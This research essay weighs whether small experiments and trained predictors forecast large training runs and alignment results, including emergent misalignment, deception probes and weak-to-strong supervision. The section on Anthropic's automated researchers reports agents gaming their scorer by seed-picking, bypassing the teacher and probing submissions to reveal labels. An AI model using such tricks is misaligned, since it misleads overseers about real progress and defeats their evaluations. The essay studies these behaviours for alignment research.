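These tests are modest in scale. The largest model has 7 billion parameters, about 2.3 times as many as the next largest. In the reinforcement learning task, the model size doesn't change, and in the pretraining task, the agent has already trained on results for the largest model size, though with fewer tokens. The four tasks include only 11 different high-scale settings in total. The agent also chooses from a fixed set of options, so it never has to propose a new method. With 18 combinations and five tries, random guessing would find the best combination 28% of the time.

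Most of the improvement in regret seems to come from better choices, though some comes from better formatting. Almost a fifth of the untrained agent's calls were invalid. Reinforcement learning alone nearly eliminated invalid calls, but regret fell only from 0.247 to 0.190. Adding reinforcement learning after distillation cut regret from 0.144 to 0.035, with little change in the share of valid calls.

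The exact figure of 0.035 may be somewhat optimistic. The published training script uses the test set as validation data and evaluates the agent on it every five steps. If Guo and colleagues used those scores to decide when to stop training or which version to keep, they selected the agent using the same problems they later tested it on.

It is harder to tell why the trained agent made better choices. Removing the lower-scale results from the untrained agent's prompt raised its regret from 0.247 to 0.302, so it made some use of them. Guo and colleagues did not run the same test on the trained agent, which leaves two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to read a trend in whatever results it receives, which could help with a new kind of decision. Or it may have memorised which configurations tend to work in these four tasks, in which case it would hardly need the results in the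 prompt. The medium-scale results in the test prompt come from experiments that the agent also trained on, so it could know them even if they were removed from the prompt.

Giving the trained agent the same test problems without the lower-scale results could distinguish these explanations. If its regret stayed near 0.035, most of the knowledge would be in its weights. If its regret rose sharply, the agent would be relying on the lower-scale results in the prompt. Testing it on a fifth kind of decision could then show whether it had learned a general way to use them. The first test would need no new training runs because the lookup table already contains the answers.

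## Does the skill reach expensive and frontier-scale experiments?

A predictor trained on small runs can fail on a large, expensive project in three ways. The recipe that works best in small runs may do worse than its alternatives at the larger scale. The predictor may also become less accurate, because it has never trained on results from runs of that size. Finally, the project may raise questions that don't come up in small runs, such as what to do when a better dataset appears halfway through training.

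A predictor can still be right when a result changes with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms that help little or even hurt in small runs but help more as compute grows. One example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. In Davidson's invented numbers, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs) and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

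If the benefit grows by the same factor, about 1.3, with each tenfold increase in compute, the design would be only half as efficient as an ordinary network at 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly a five-minute run on one H100. An agent that keeps only the designs that win five-minute runs would discard it. A predictor that had learned the trend would correctly predict that the design does worse than an ordinary network in the five-minute run and better in the large one.

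### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

The main reason for optimism is that small and large models use the same kinds of layers, optimizers and text, so a setting that makes a small run unstable may do so in a large run for the same reason. A predictor that trains on several sizes can also learn how an effect changes with size, as AutoLLMResearch tries to teach its agent to do. The predictor can also study far more experiments than any researcher will see in a career. Some knowledge already carries over between families of small models, both in the research world model study and in LM2LM's test on an unseen family.

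The most obvious problem is that there are few large runs to learn from. OpenAI's published record of its base models (models that have had no reinforcement learning yet) lists 13 since GPT-3.5 in 2022. Some behaviour may also appear only at scale. Changes to a recipe can also interact. Twenty changes make 190 pairs and about a million combinations, and each large run tests one combination.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the skill reaches frontier-scale experiments. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that OpenAI hesitated to publish its record because it gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. But secrecy mostly limits public evidence. A company can still train a predictor on its own records, and if the skill transfers, the company may find out before outsiders do.

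### How often small results hold

In DataDecide, 150M-parameter models predicted which of two text collections would be better at 1B with 80% accuracy, but that figure is an average over benchmarks with very different results. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the better collection for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target runs. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions beat guessing only when they came from partly trained versions of the 1B models. On three other benchmarks, small models gave no useful signal until compute passed a threshold.

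Some of this apparent new behaviour comes from the way benchmarks count answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%. If a better dataset raises the right answer to 28%, the model still picks the wrong one and its accuracy doesn't change. Magnusson and colleagues found that using measures based on these probabilities made results on five benchmarks, including two for programming, more than 80% predictable at the 1B scale with 0.01% of the compute. Questions made from very small runs should therefore be about probabilities or loss instead of accuracy.

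The size of the gap in compute also matters. At DataDecide's fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a 1B run takes about 44 times as much compute as a 150M run, but still only about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOPs would take slightly more than three further 44-fold increases. If each increase independently reversed a fifth of all pairs, the 1B ranking would be right on 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 61% of pairs after three increases. That is probably too pessimistic, because reversals should mostly affect pairs that were close to begin with. Nobody has published results for the 25 collections at 10²⁶ FLOPs, so the true figure is unknown.

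These figures concern only the choice of training text. For settings such as the learning rate, large runs may be easier to predict than small ones. Lourie and colleagues estimated that the number of independent directions that matter when tuning a model fell to about one as models grew. They also tried to model how the best settings change with size, and found that ignoring size was a strong baseline. This helps accuracy, but it also means that good judgment about these settings saves less in a large run.

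Experts have made expensive mistakes when extrapolating from small runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that as compute grows, the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. Between the two papers, according to Lourie and colleagues, developers trained large models on too little data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that mainly distort small runs, such as how long the learning rate takes to warm up. A predictor trained on thousands of runs with the same flaw would have learned the same wrong rule, and more such runs would only have increased its confidence in that rule.

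Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that a straight line, after suitable transformation, fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend. Forecasts of a benchmark score therefore need checking. But the 39% figure doesn't measure how often small runs pick the right option, since two options can follow irregular curves and still keep their order.

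Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They find that a simple power law describes how benchmark accuracy changes with compute when the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes some of the earlier failures to averaging the loss over all tokens, which hides useful detail, and instead gives a neural network each token's loss separately. These findings are compatible with the 39% figure if scores are predictable mainly when the recipe stays fixed.

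Lourie and colleagues rely on a similar condition in their newer work. Models with the same loss have the same abilities, even with different architectures, as long as the training data is the same. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, had to compare models on benchmarks because they varied the data. They crossed model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with datasets from the same years, and found that at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If many improvements to models are scale-dependent in Davidson's sense, the gain from better models could be much larger at 10²⁵ FLOPs. A laboratory that moved its researchers from architecture to data because of this result would be assuming that it still holds with a million times as much compute.

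### Forecasts recorded before the run

Recording a forecast before the run makes it better evidence, because nobody can then choose the curve that happens to fit. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has done this at the largest scale. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a series of models trained with a single recipe, which sets the model's shape and learning rate for any compute budget. The team used the smaller models to forecast the final loss of a run with 25 billion parameters and about 10²³ FLOPs. The forecast was within 0.2% and took 300 times less compute than the run.

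This is strong evidence that small and large runs share the same mechanisms, but the forecast covered only one recipe, which the team had designed to scale predictably. Choosing between recipes needs more precision. At a loss of 2.5, an error of 0.2% is 0.005, which is enough to reverse the order of two recipes that differ by 0.004 unless both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

Marin later recorded a loss forecast for a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast as 2.252. The actual loss was lower, which is good for the model but still a forecasting error. If a project counts only disappointing results as errors, its forecasters will learn to be pessimistic.

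Delphi also shows why five-minute runs can't answer some questions directly. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, the models' benchmark accuracy stayed near chance while the probabilities behind their answers improved smoothly. A five-minute run uses about 1/10,000 of that compute. The team therefore forecast the probabilities first, then converted them into accuracy with a curve fitted to large models that others had already trained. That conversion may fail for a model unlike any of those.

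The leading companies' runs may be closer in scale to Marin's than most people assume. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and often much less. Those runs are less than 1,000 times the size of Delphi's largest, and Delphi's forecast covered a factor of 300. Forecasting the loss of a frontier run looks feasible if the recipe is stable, but frontier recipes change often.

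### What happens when methods change

OpenAI's pretraining losses show how badly extrapolation can fail when a trend changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, plots the models' losses on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code by release date and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Extending the first line by nine months, to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, predicts a loss about 0.10 too high.

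The choice of line greatly changes the forecast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach that range in about two and a half months and pass through it within four, whereas reaching it at the old rate would take a year and a half.

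However, a trend line through release dates is a different kind of forecast from a scale ladder, because it combines the effects of more compute, better methods and decisions about when to train. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation for the bend is a backlog, because OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research and a series of larger runs within a few months. If so, someone with access to OpenAI's small experiments might have foreseen the improvement, while outsiders had only the past releases as evidence.

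The bend is therefore good evidence against predicting a company's progress from its past models. We can learn little from it about whether small experiments predict large ones, because OpenAI did not publish the small experiments or its forecasts for each run, which a predictor would use. A ladder of small experiments rebuilt with the new methods might have forecast every 2026 model accurately.

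The bend could also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, and notes that the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the graph's shape, which thezvi thinks is possible but doubtful.

The losses 机器之心 lists for Anthropic's released models don't show much of the sharp steepening it describes in 2026. They fell by about 0.018 a year from the first Claude in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by less than 0.03 a year from then to Claude Fable 5.2. The loss of Anthropic's unreleased models fell faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November. Anthropic and OpenAI test on different text, so only the changes in their rates of improvement can be compared. A straight line would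 have predicted Anthropic's losses fairly well and OpenAI's very badly, and a forecaster couldn't have told from the earlier points which company was about to speed up.

Even a perfect forecast of loss leaves out much of what a company wants to know. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. He is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 work on scaling. According to figures 机器之心 reports from his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of a combined capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, so anyone choosing by loss would have picked it over the more capable o1.

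Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, capability still rises 52% as fast as it does for the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). It's unclear whether the same is true of the leading companies' models. If it is, a predictor trained only on pretraining questions will miss about half of the progress. That half comes largely from reinforcement learning, where runs are expensive and small trained predictors have done worst.

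The link between loss and particular abilities is even weaker. thezvi quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, but nobody had singled out that number in print before then. A predictor trained on thousands of losses from small models would have had no examples of such a breakthrough to learn from.

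### The largest tests of trained predictors

Marin's forecasts come from fitted formulas, and no published test of a trained predictor comes close to their scale. The largest model in a clear test of extrapolation has 7 billion parameters. AutoLLMResearch's agent chose fine-tuning data for that model after practising on 3-billion-parameter models, but fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining. In pretraining, Zhang and colleagues' language model forecast runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters, and AutoLLMResearch's agent chose settings for runs of at most about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is about 300 times less compute than Delphi's largest run and 300,000 times less than 10²⁶ FLOPs.

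The trained readers in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* also forecast some runs with 7B models, but only after seeing the first fifth of each run, so these forecasts don't test whether the readers could have advised against starting a run. TasteVal measures research judgment more broadly, but its largest tasks take only 40 GPU-hours.

There is almost no direct evidence on whether a trained predictor becomes less accurate at scale. Zhang and colleagues' model still predicted more accurately than a fitted curve when tested on models about three times larger than those it had learned from. This is encouraging, but frontier runs are so much larger that the result is very weak evidence about them.

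### Decisions that small runs never pose

Large projects run for months, and their circumstances change, but a five-minute run ends before that can happen. According to Marin's account of training its 8B model, the team added new datasets between 11.1 and 12.75 trillion tokens into the run, including some released since its previous attempt at the same step. The phases of the run "were not planned in advance", and the team made decisions as timelines and the available data changed.

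Small experiments still helped the Marin team, which used short training runs to choose the text for a cooldown, a late phase of training in which the learning rate falls. Once someone has noticed a choice like this, they can often turn part of it into a question that a small experiment can answer. But a predictor trained on questions that are already formulated gets no practice at noticing the choice, or at deciding whether a better model is worth a delay. The team also had to work on how well its model responded to fine-tuning, a problem that a forecast of pretraining loss would not have revealed.

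Decisions like these are hard to score because the team tries only one option. A project could still estimate how common they are if its researchers recorded each major decision as they made it, along with any small experiment that could have informed it. The third kind of failure would be minor if nine in ten decisions had a useful small experiment, but if only three in ten did, even a perfect predictor of small runs would leave most of the project's decisions to people's judgment.

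### A test of transfer

The other two kinds of failure are easier to test. An experimenter could train copies of one base model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 cheap questions, and keep an untrained copy for comparison. Training three copies at each number would show how much the results depend on luck. All the questions would come from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the runs should cover several model sizes so that the copies can learn trends. At 25 cents each, 100,000 five-minute runs cost $25,000. A thousand runs at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would add about $21,000.

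The test questions would ask which of two recipes reaches the lower loss at 10²² FLOPs, a thousandfold jump. The copies would answer them alongside three rivals:

- the rule that the winner of the largest small run stays ahead
- a fitted curve, whose form the experimenter fixes in advance
- a panel of researchers who have trained models of about that size

Everyone would get the same results from small runs, and the researchers would have days to answer, as long as they would take over a real decision of this size. Before any large run starts, the experimenter would publish a cryptographic hash of all the answers, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the answers.

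The number of large runs depends on how often the predictor and the curve disagree. Suppose the curve is right on 80% of questions and the predictor on 90%. The predictor alone might be right on 13% and the curve alone on 3%. If d is the share of questions on which exactly one is right (0.16) and δ is the difference in accuracy (0.10), the number of questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

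n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ² ≈ 123.

At two new runs per question, 123 questions would take 246 large runs. Most of those runs wouldn't help compare the predictor with the curve, because the two give the same answer on 84% of the questions. The experimenter already has the sealed answers, so can run only the questions on which they differ. The predictor should beat the curve on about 81% of those. A test with 20 such questions would take only 40 runs. The predictor would need to win at least 15 of the 20, and would have an 84% chance of doing so.

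The table assumes that an H100 costs $3 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

| Size of each large run | Cost per run | 40 runs | 246 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOPs | $2,100 | $83,000 | $510,000 |
| 10²² FLOPs | $21,000 | $830,000 | $5.1 million |
| 10²³ FLOPs | $210,000 | $8.3 million | $51 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOPs | $210 million | $8.3 billion | $51 billion |

Forty runs is close to the minimum. If seed noise reverses one answer in ten, the predictor wins only 75% of the disagreements, and the test needs about 30 questions, or 60 runs. If the predictor's real advantage is smaller, so that it wins two disagreements in three, the test needs about 70 questions, or 140 runs. The questions must also be about different changes, because twenty versions of one change to the learning rate would give little more evidence than one question.

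The same method can compare the trained copies with each other, using questions on which the copy trained on 1,000 examples disagrees with the one trained on 100,000. If the second copy is better on new questions from small experiments but no better at 10²², it is learning something from the extra questions that doesn't transfer. If it is better on both, making more of these questions is worthwhile. If the trained copies beat the untrained one but not the curve, a laboratory could fit the curve instead of paying for the training.

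Nobody can afford this test at 10²⁶ FLOPs. A laboratory could instead repeat it at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² and check whether the predictor's advantage shrinks as the jump in compute grows. Companies could also seal numerical forecasts for large runs they already plan to do, then compare the predictor's errors with the curve's. With 13 runs, as many as OpenAI has published, they would have a good chance of detecting an advantage only if the predictor's forecast was closer to the result than the curve's in about four runs out of five.

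A company with good records could test this sooner because it wouldn't need new large runs. It could train a predictor only on experiments from before 2025, have it forecast the results of the large runs of 2025 and 2026, and compare the forecasts with what happened. The base model's training data would also have to end before 2025, since a newer model may have been trained on reports of the results. Only the companies that made those large runs have the necessary records.

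## Which alignment questions can small experiments answer?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and to check whether they do. Small experiments can answer some of its questions, but most published work on predicting experiment results is about loss or benchmark scores. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* scores all nine of its settings by text prediction, accuracy or speed, and Bansal and colleagues used Kaggle competitions, which have a ready-made score. Jaffe and Sherburn include some work closer to alignment, such as making models resist adversarial prompts, but they chose only tasks that are easy to verify.

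*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why alignment is harder to measure than loss. A researcher can try to lower a model's loss by repeatedly training it, measuring the loss and changing something, but can't safely release a model to see whether it would do serious harm in the real world. Researchers usually rely instead on honesty tests, readings of the model's internal state and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge what the results imply about how the model would behave in the real world, and that judgment may be systematically wrong.

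An alignment question can resolve quickly only if a model small enough for cheap experiments shows the behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner try to fix a failure in a model only if the model's starting score on every relevant safety benchmark is between 0.05 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Above 0.9 there is little left to fix, and below 0.05 the model may be unable to do the task.

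Researchers also have to agree on a measure before the experiment. The result must not be obvious, as it would be if they trained a model on thousands of insults and asked whether it became ruder.

### Does narrow training change behaviour elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a model on data with a narrow flaw can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, from 2025, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people in answers to unrelated questions.

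A sample question is whether fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of business advice that flatters the client makes it choose the deceptive answer more often on 200 multiple-choice questions.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) made more than 5,000 questions like this from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. The answer is yes only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. One fine-tuned model can be used to answer 16 questions, which reduces the training needed but means the 426 test questions could come from as few as 27 fine-tuned models.

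The table gives each forecaster's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random "yes" case as riskier than a random "no" case. Random guessing scores 0.5. About 22% of the test answers are "yes", so always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.172.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 22% | 0.5 | 0.172 |
| Inkling, an open model, before training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
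| Inkling trained on examples of reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling trained on the answers alone | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Formula fitted to the same four signals | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Leading models scored AUROCs of only 0.48 to 0.65 when given just a description of the case and a sample of the data. So the answers are hard to guess, and training on past answers helps. The best forecaster is a simple formula that uses four signals: how often this misbehaviour emerged in other runs, how strongly the data push towards it, how broadly they push towards any misbehaviour, and how often the model misbehaved beforehand.

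The formula relies almost entirely on the third signal, so it has mainly learned that thoroughly corrupt data corrupt a model in many ways. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 1,000 training questions. A formula with four inputs can't learn much from more questions, but a language model might. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest training one by reinforcement learning on these answers, though they haven't tried it.

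The question also has to specify how long training lasts. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), one model had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 without becoming misaligned, but it became misaligned later in the same run. If the question were whether this training makes the model misaligned, the right answer would be no at step 8 and yes at step 40.

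An experiment may also give a different result on a small model than on a large one. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, consistently became misaligned. Other training data have stronger effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts 27% to 35% of the time.

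Chen, Lee and colleagues derived their formula from 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones, which gives some evidence that forecasts work for stronger models. But the strongest of those five, such as GPT-4.1, are far behind today's best. Even a correct prediction for a frontier model would not show how it behaves outside a multiple-choice test. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove risky training examples, models usually chose fewer bad answers, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was within the margin of error.

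A predictor might do better if it could see a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads a prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations from before narrow fine-tuning could predict the model's alignment scores afterward.

### Does a probe still work on new data?

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, such as whether the model is lying. It could be useful for monitoring but may work only on data similar to its training data.

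Suppose we train a probe to detect a model's lies in role-playing scenarios. Will it reach an AUROC above 0.8 when detecting whether the same model is deliberately doing badly on a test?

Small experiments can answer whether a deception probe still works on data unlike its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. In one test the answer was no, with an AUROC of 0.606. The same probe scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two datasets about lies to cover up insider trading, so the answer depends on the new data in a way that isn't obvious. These experiments also need very little computing, since fitting a probe takes far less than fine-tuning a model.

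Probes trained directly on the new data scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the model did represent the difference, but the original probe had learned to rely on signs specific to role-playing. Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into 100 directions and asked a language model which ones seemed to reflect something general about deception. Using a probe restricted to the 19 best-rated directions raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881 on one of the insider-trading datasets, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on the deliberate failures. The language model rated the directions without seeing the new data, so it was already doing a version of the prediction task, with some success.

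Some probes transfer to new topics for the wrong reason. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies may all have followed the same template, in which case the probe could have detected the template rather than the lying. A predictor trained on such results would overestimate how well lie detectors work. A better experiment would train the probe on one form of lying and test it on another.

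A correct prediction about a sound probe would still leave a lot unknown about a frontier model, which might represent deception differently or lie for different reasons. It would also be hard to tell when the probe was right. Yoo and Skapars had GPT-4o label each response as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and dropped the ambiguous ones. Anyone monitoring a real system has to handle ambiguous responses too. Baig and colleagues also point out that detecting deception depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to the model.

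### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model label data and training a stronger model on those labels. They measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

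For example, if a 1-billion-parameter model labels texts for an 8-billion-parameter model, how much of the gap will a given training method recover on texts from a new source?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) could supply answers for eight methods. With two Llama models, the teacher was right 68.17% of the time, and the student would have reached 72.15% if trained on correct labels. Simply training the student on the teacher's labels gave 68.60%, which recovered 0.43 / 3.98 ≈ 11% of the gap. RAVEN, the method the paper introduces, recovered 75%. The worst method recovered −29%, meaning the student did worse than its teacher. With two Qwen models, recovery ranged from −43% to 86%.

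It's better to ask how much of the gap a method will recover than whether it will recover more than half, because only RAVEN did, and always answering no would be right for seven of the eight methods. The share recovered is noisy, though, because the gap between the Llama models is only four points. An error of 0.2 points in the student's accuracy changes the share by about five percentage points.

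A correct prediction would not settle the most important case, in which people supervise a superhuman system. The measure requires correct labels, which those people may not have. Their mistakes may also be very different from a small model's.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had made rapid progress on this problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces, a shared forum, code storage and a remote server that scored their predictions. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters and the student model had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer.

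Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had. The agents also did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. When they could choose their own steps, they ran small experiments to test an idea before committing to full training.

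The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also worked out which model had written each solution and how reliable that model was.
- Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest.
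- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten over hundreds of hours.

Some of the 97% may therefore come from repeated testing on the same data. The comparison with people also favors the agents, which could invent new methods and had far more working hours. Results on other tasks are better evidence. With only its settings retuned, the best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, where the human result was about half that. The second method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. So the agents found something useful beyond the original dataset, though not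 all of it was reliable.

In a test on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the methods improved performance by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas, which had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data. Nobody seems to have reported testing the 97% method on a large model. The researchers suspect the trial failed because their way of extracting the model's preferences was crude, so the result is weak evidence for or against the method working on larger models.

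Anthropic suggests that running huge numbers of experiments might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible when a run takes two hours and returns a clear score. If it's true, predictions would be less valuable for such problems.

Agents like these could also produce training questions. In a follow-up from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. Before each run, the agent had to write a full description of its method, and nobody could change that description afterwards. The project produced 1,601 descriptions, and a predictor could read each one and forecast the run's result.

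For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. A monitor flagged 2.4% of the methods for cheating, mostly for rerunning the same training in the hope of a lucky score. But the reported methods also made all ten models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 points for five of the failures, and the capability check was too imprecise to reject them.

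### What small experiments can't settle

Some alignment questions are conceptual, and no experiment will answer them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of how to combine evidence into an overall judgment of safety. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a model that secretly pursues its own goals. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. If they share a flaw, such as the model being able to tell when it is being tested, the chance could be as high as 10%. Small experiments can measure how often the tests fail together on weak models, but someone still has to judge whether they would fail together as often on a strong one.

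Training on questions with clear answers might improve judgment on conceptual ones, but there is little evidence that it does. In the online discussion of the benchmark by Baig and colleagues, one of the researchers expects companies to keep improving models' taste wherever results are easy to check, but is unsure how much of that improvement will carry over. The researcher argues that models would already be much better if practice on one hard-to-check benchmark transferred easily to others.

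Other behaviour appears only in highly capable models. A small model can't carry out a long, careful deception, and some failures may emerge only over days of independent work. A company can partly avoid this problem by fine-tuning a large model directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best scored 65% on an automated behaviour audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This is encouraging for failures researchers already know how to measure, but it doesn't help with failures nobody has noticed or models that don't exist yet.

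Poor measures may be the most serious problem, because more data won't fix them. A predictor trained on multiple-choice answers learns to predict those answers, whether or not they reflect how a model acts. If a laboratory then uses the predictions to choose safety methods, it will favour methods that do well on the test. A partial remedy is to train the predictor on a quick measure and regularly check it against a more realistic one, such as behaviour in long conversations.

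### Would capabilities research benefit more?

Questions about loss need no special model or measure, so a lab can make far more of them than questions about deception. A predictor trained on a mixture of the two would probably be most useful for building more capable models. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) describes the broader danger that AI labour will greatly speed up capabilities research while safety work still depends on human researchers, who are slow and scarce.

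Even questions chosen for alignment might not avoid this. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weaknesses such as poor reasoning about messy concepts and unreliability on tasks without known answers hold back both kinds of research. Fixing these weaknesses would speed up both.

The usual reply is that better prediction could help both, and is worth having because AI systems would also do more alignment work before it is too late. A commenter on the post adds that AI companies already work so hard on general research skill that outsiders would make little difference. Predicting misalignment is also useful in itself, because a developer who knows that a dataset will make a model deceptive can change the data before training on it.

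But helping alignment and capabilities research equally would still shorten the time available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment researchers need four more years and dangerous AI is five years away. If both go twice as fast, the margin shrinks from a year to six months. If capabilities research doubles its speed and alignment research gains only 20%, dangerous AI arrives ten months before the alignment work is finished. In both cases, there would be less time to pass new laws and reach international agreements, which would take about as long as before.

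The balance depends partly on whether skill at prediction carries over between capabilities and alignment research. If it does, alignment researchers can benefit from predictors trained on loss, but their own questions will also help capabilities research. Otherwise, alignment questions are safer to make but need separate funding. The weak transfer from predicting losses to predicting rewards suggests that the skill carries over poorly. A laboratory could find out by training one model on questions about loss and another on the questions from Chen, Lee and colleagues, then testing each on both sets.
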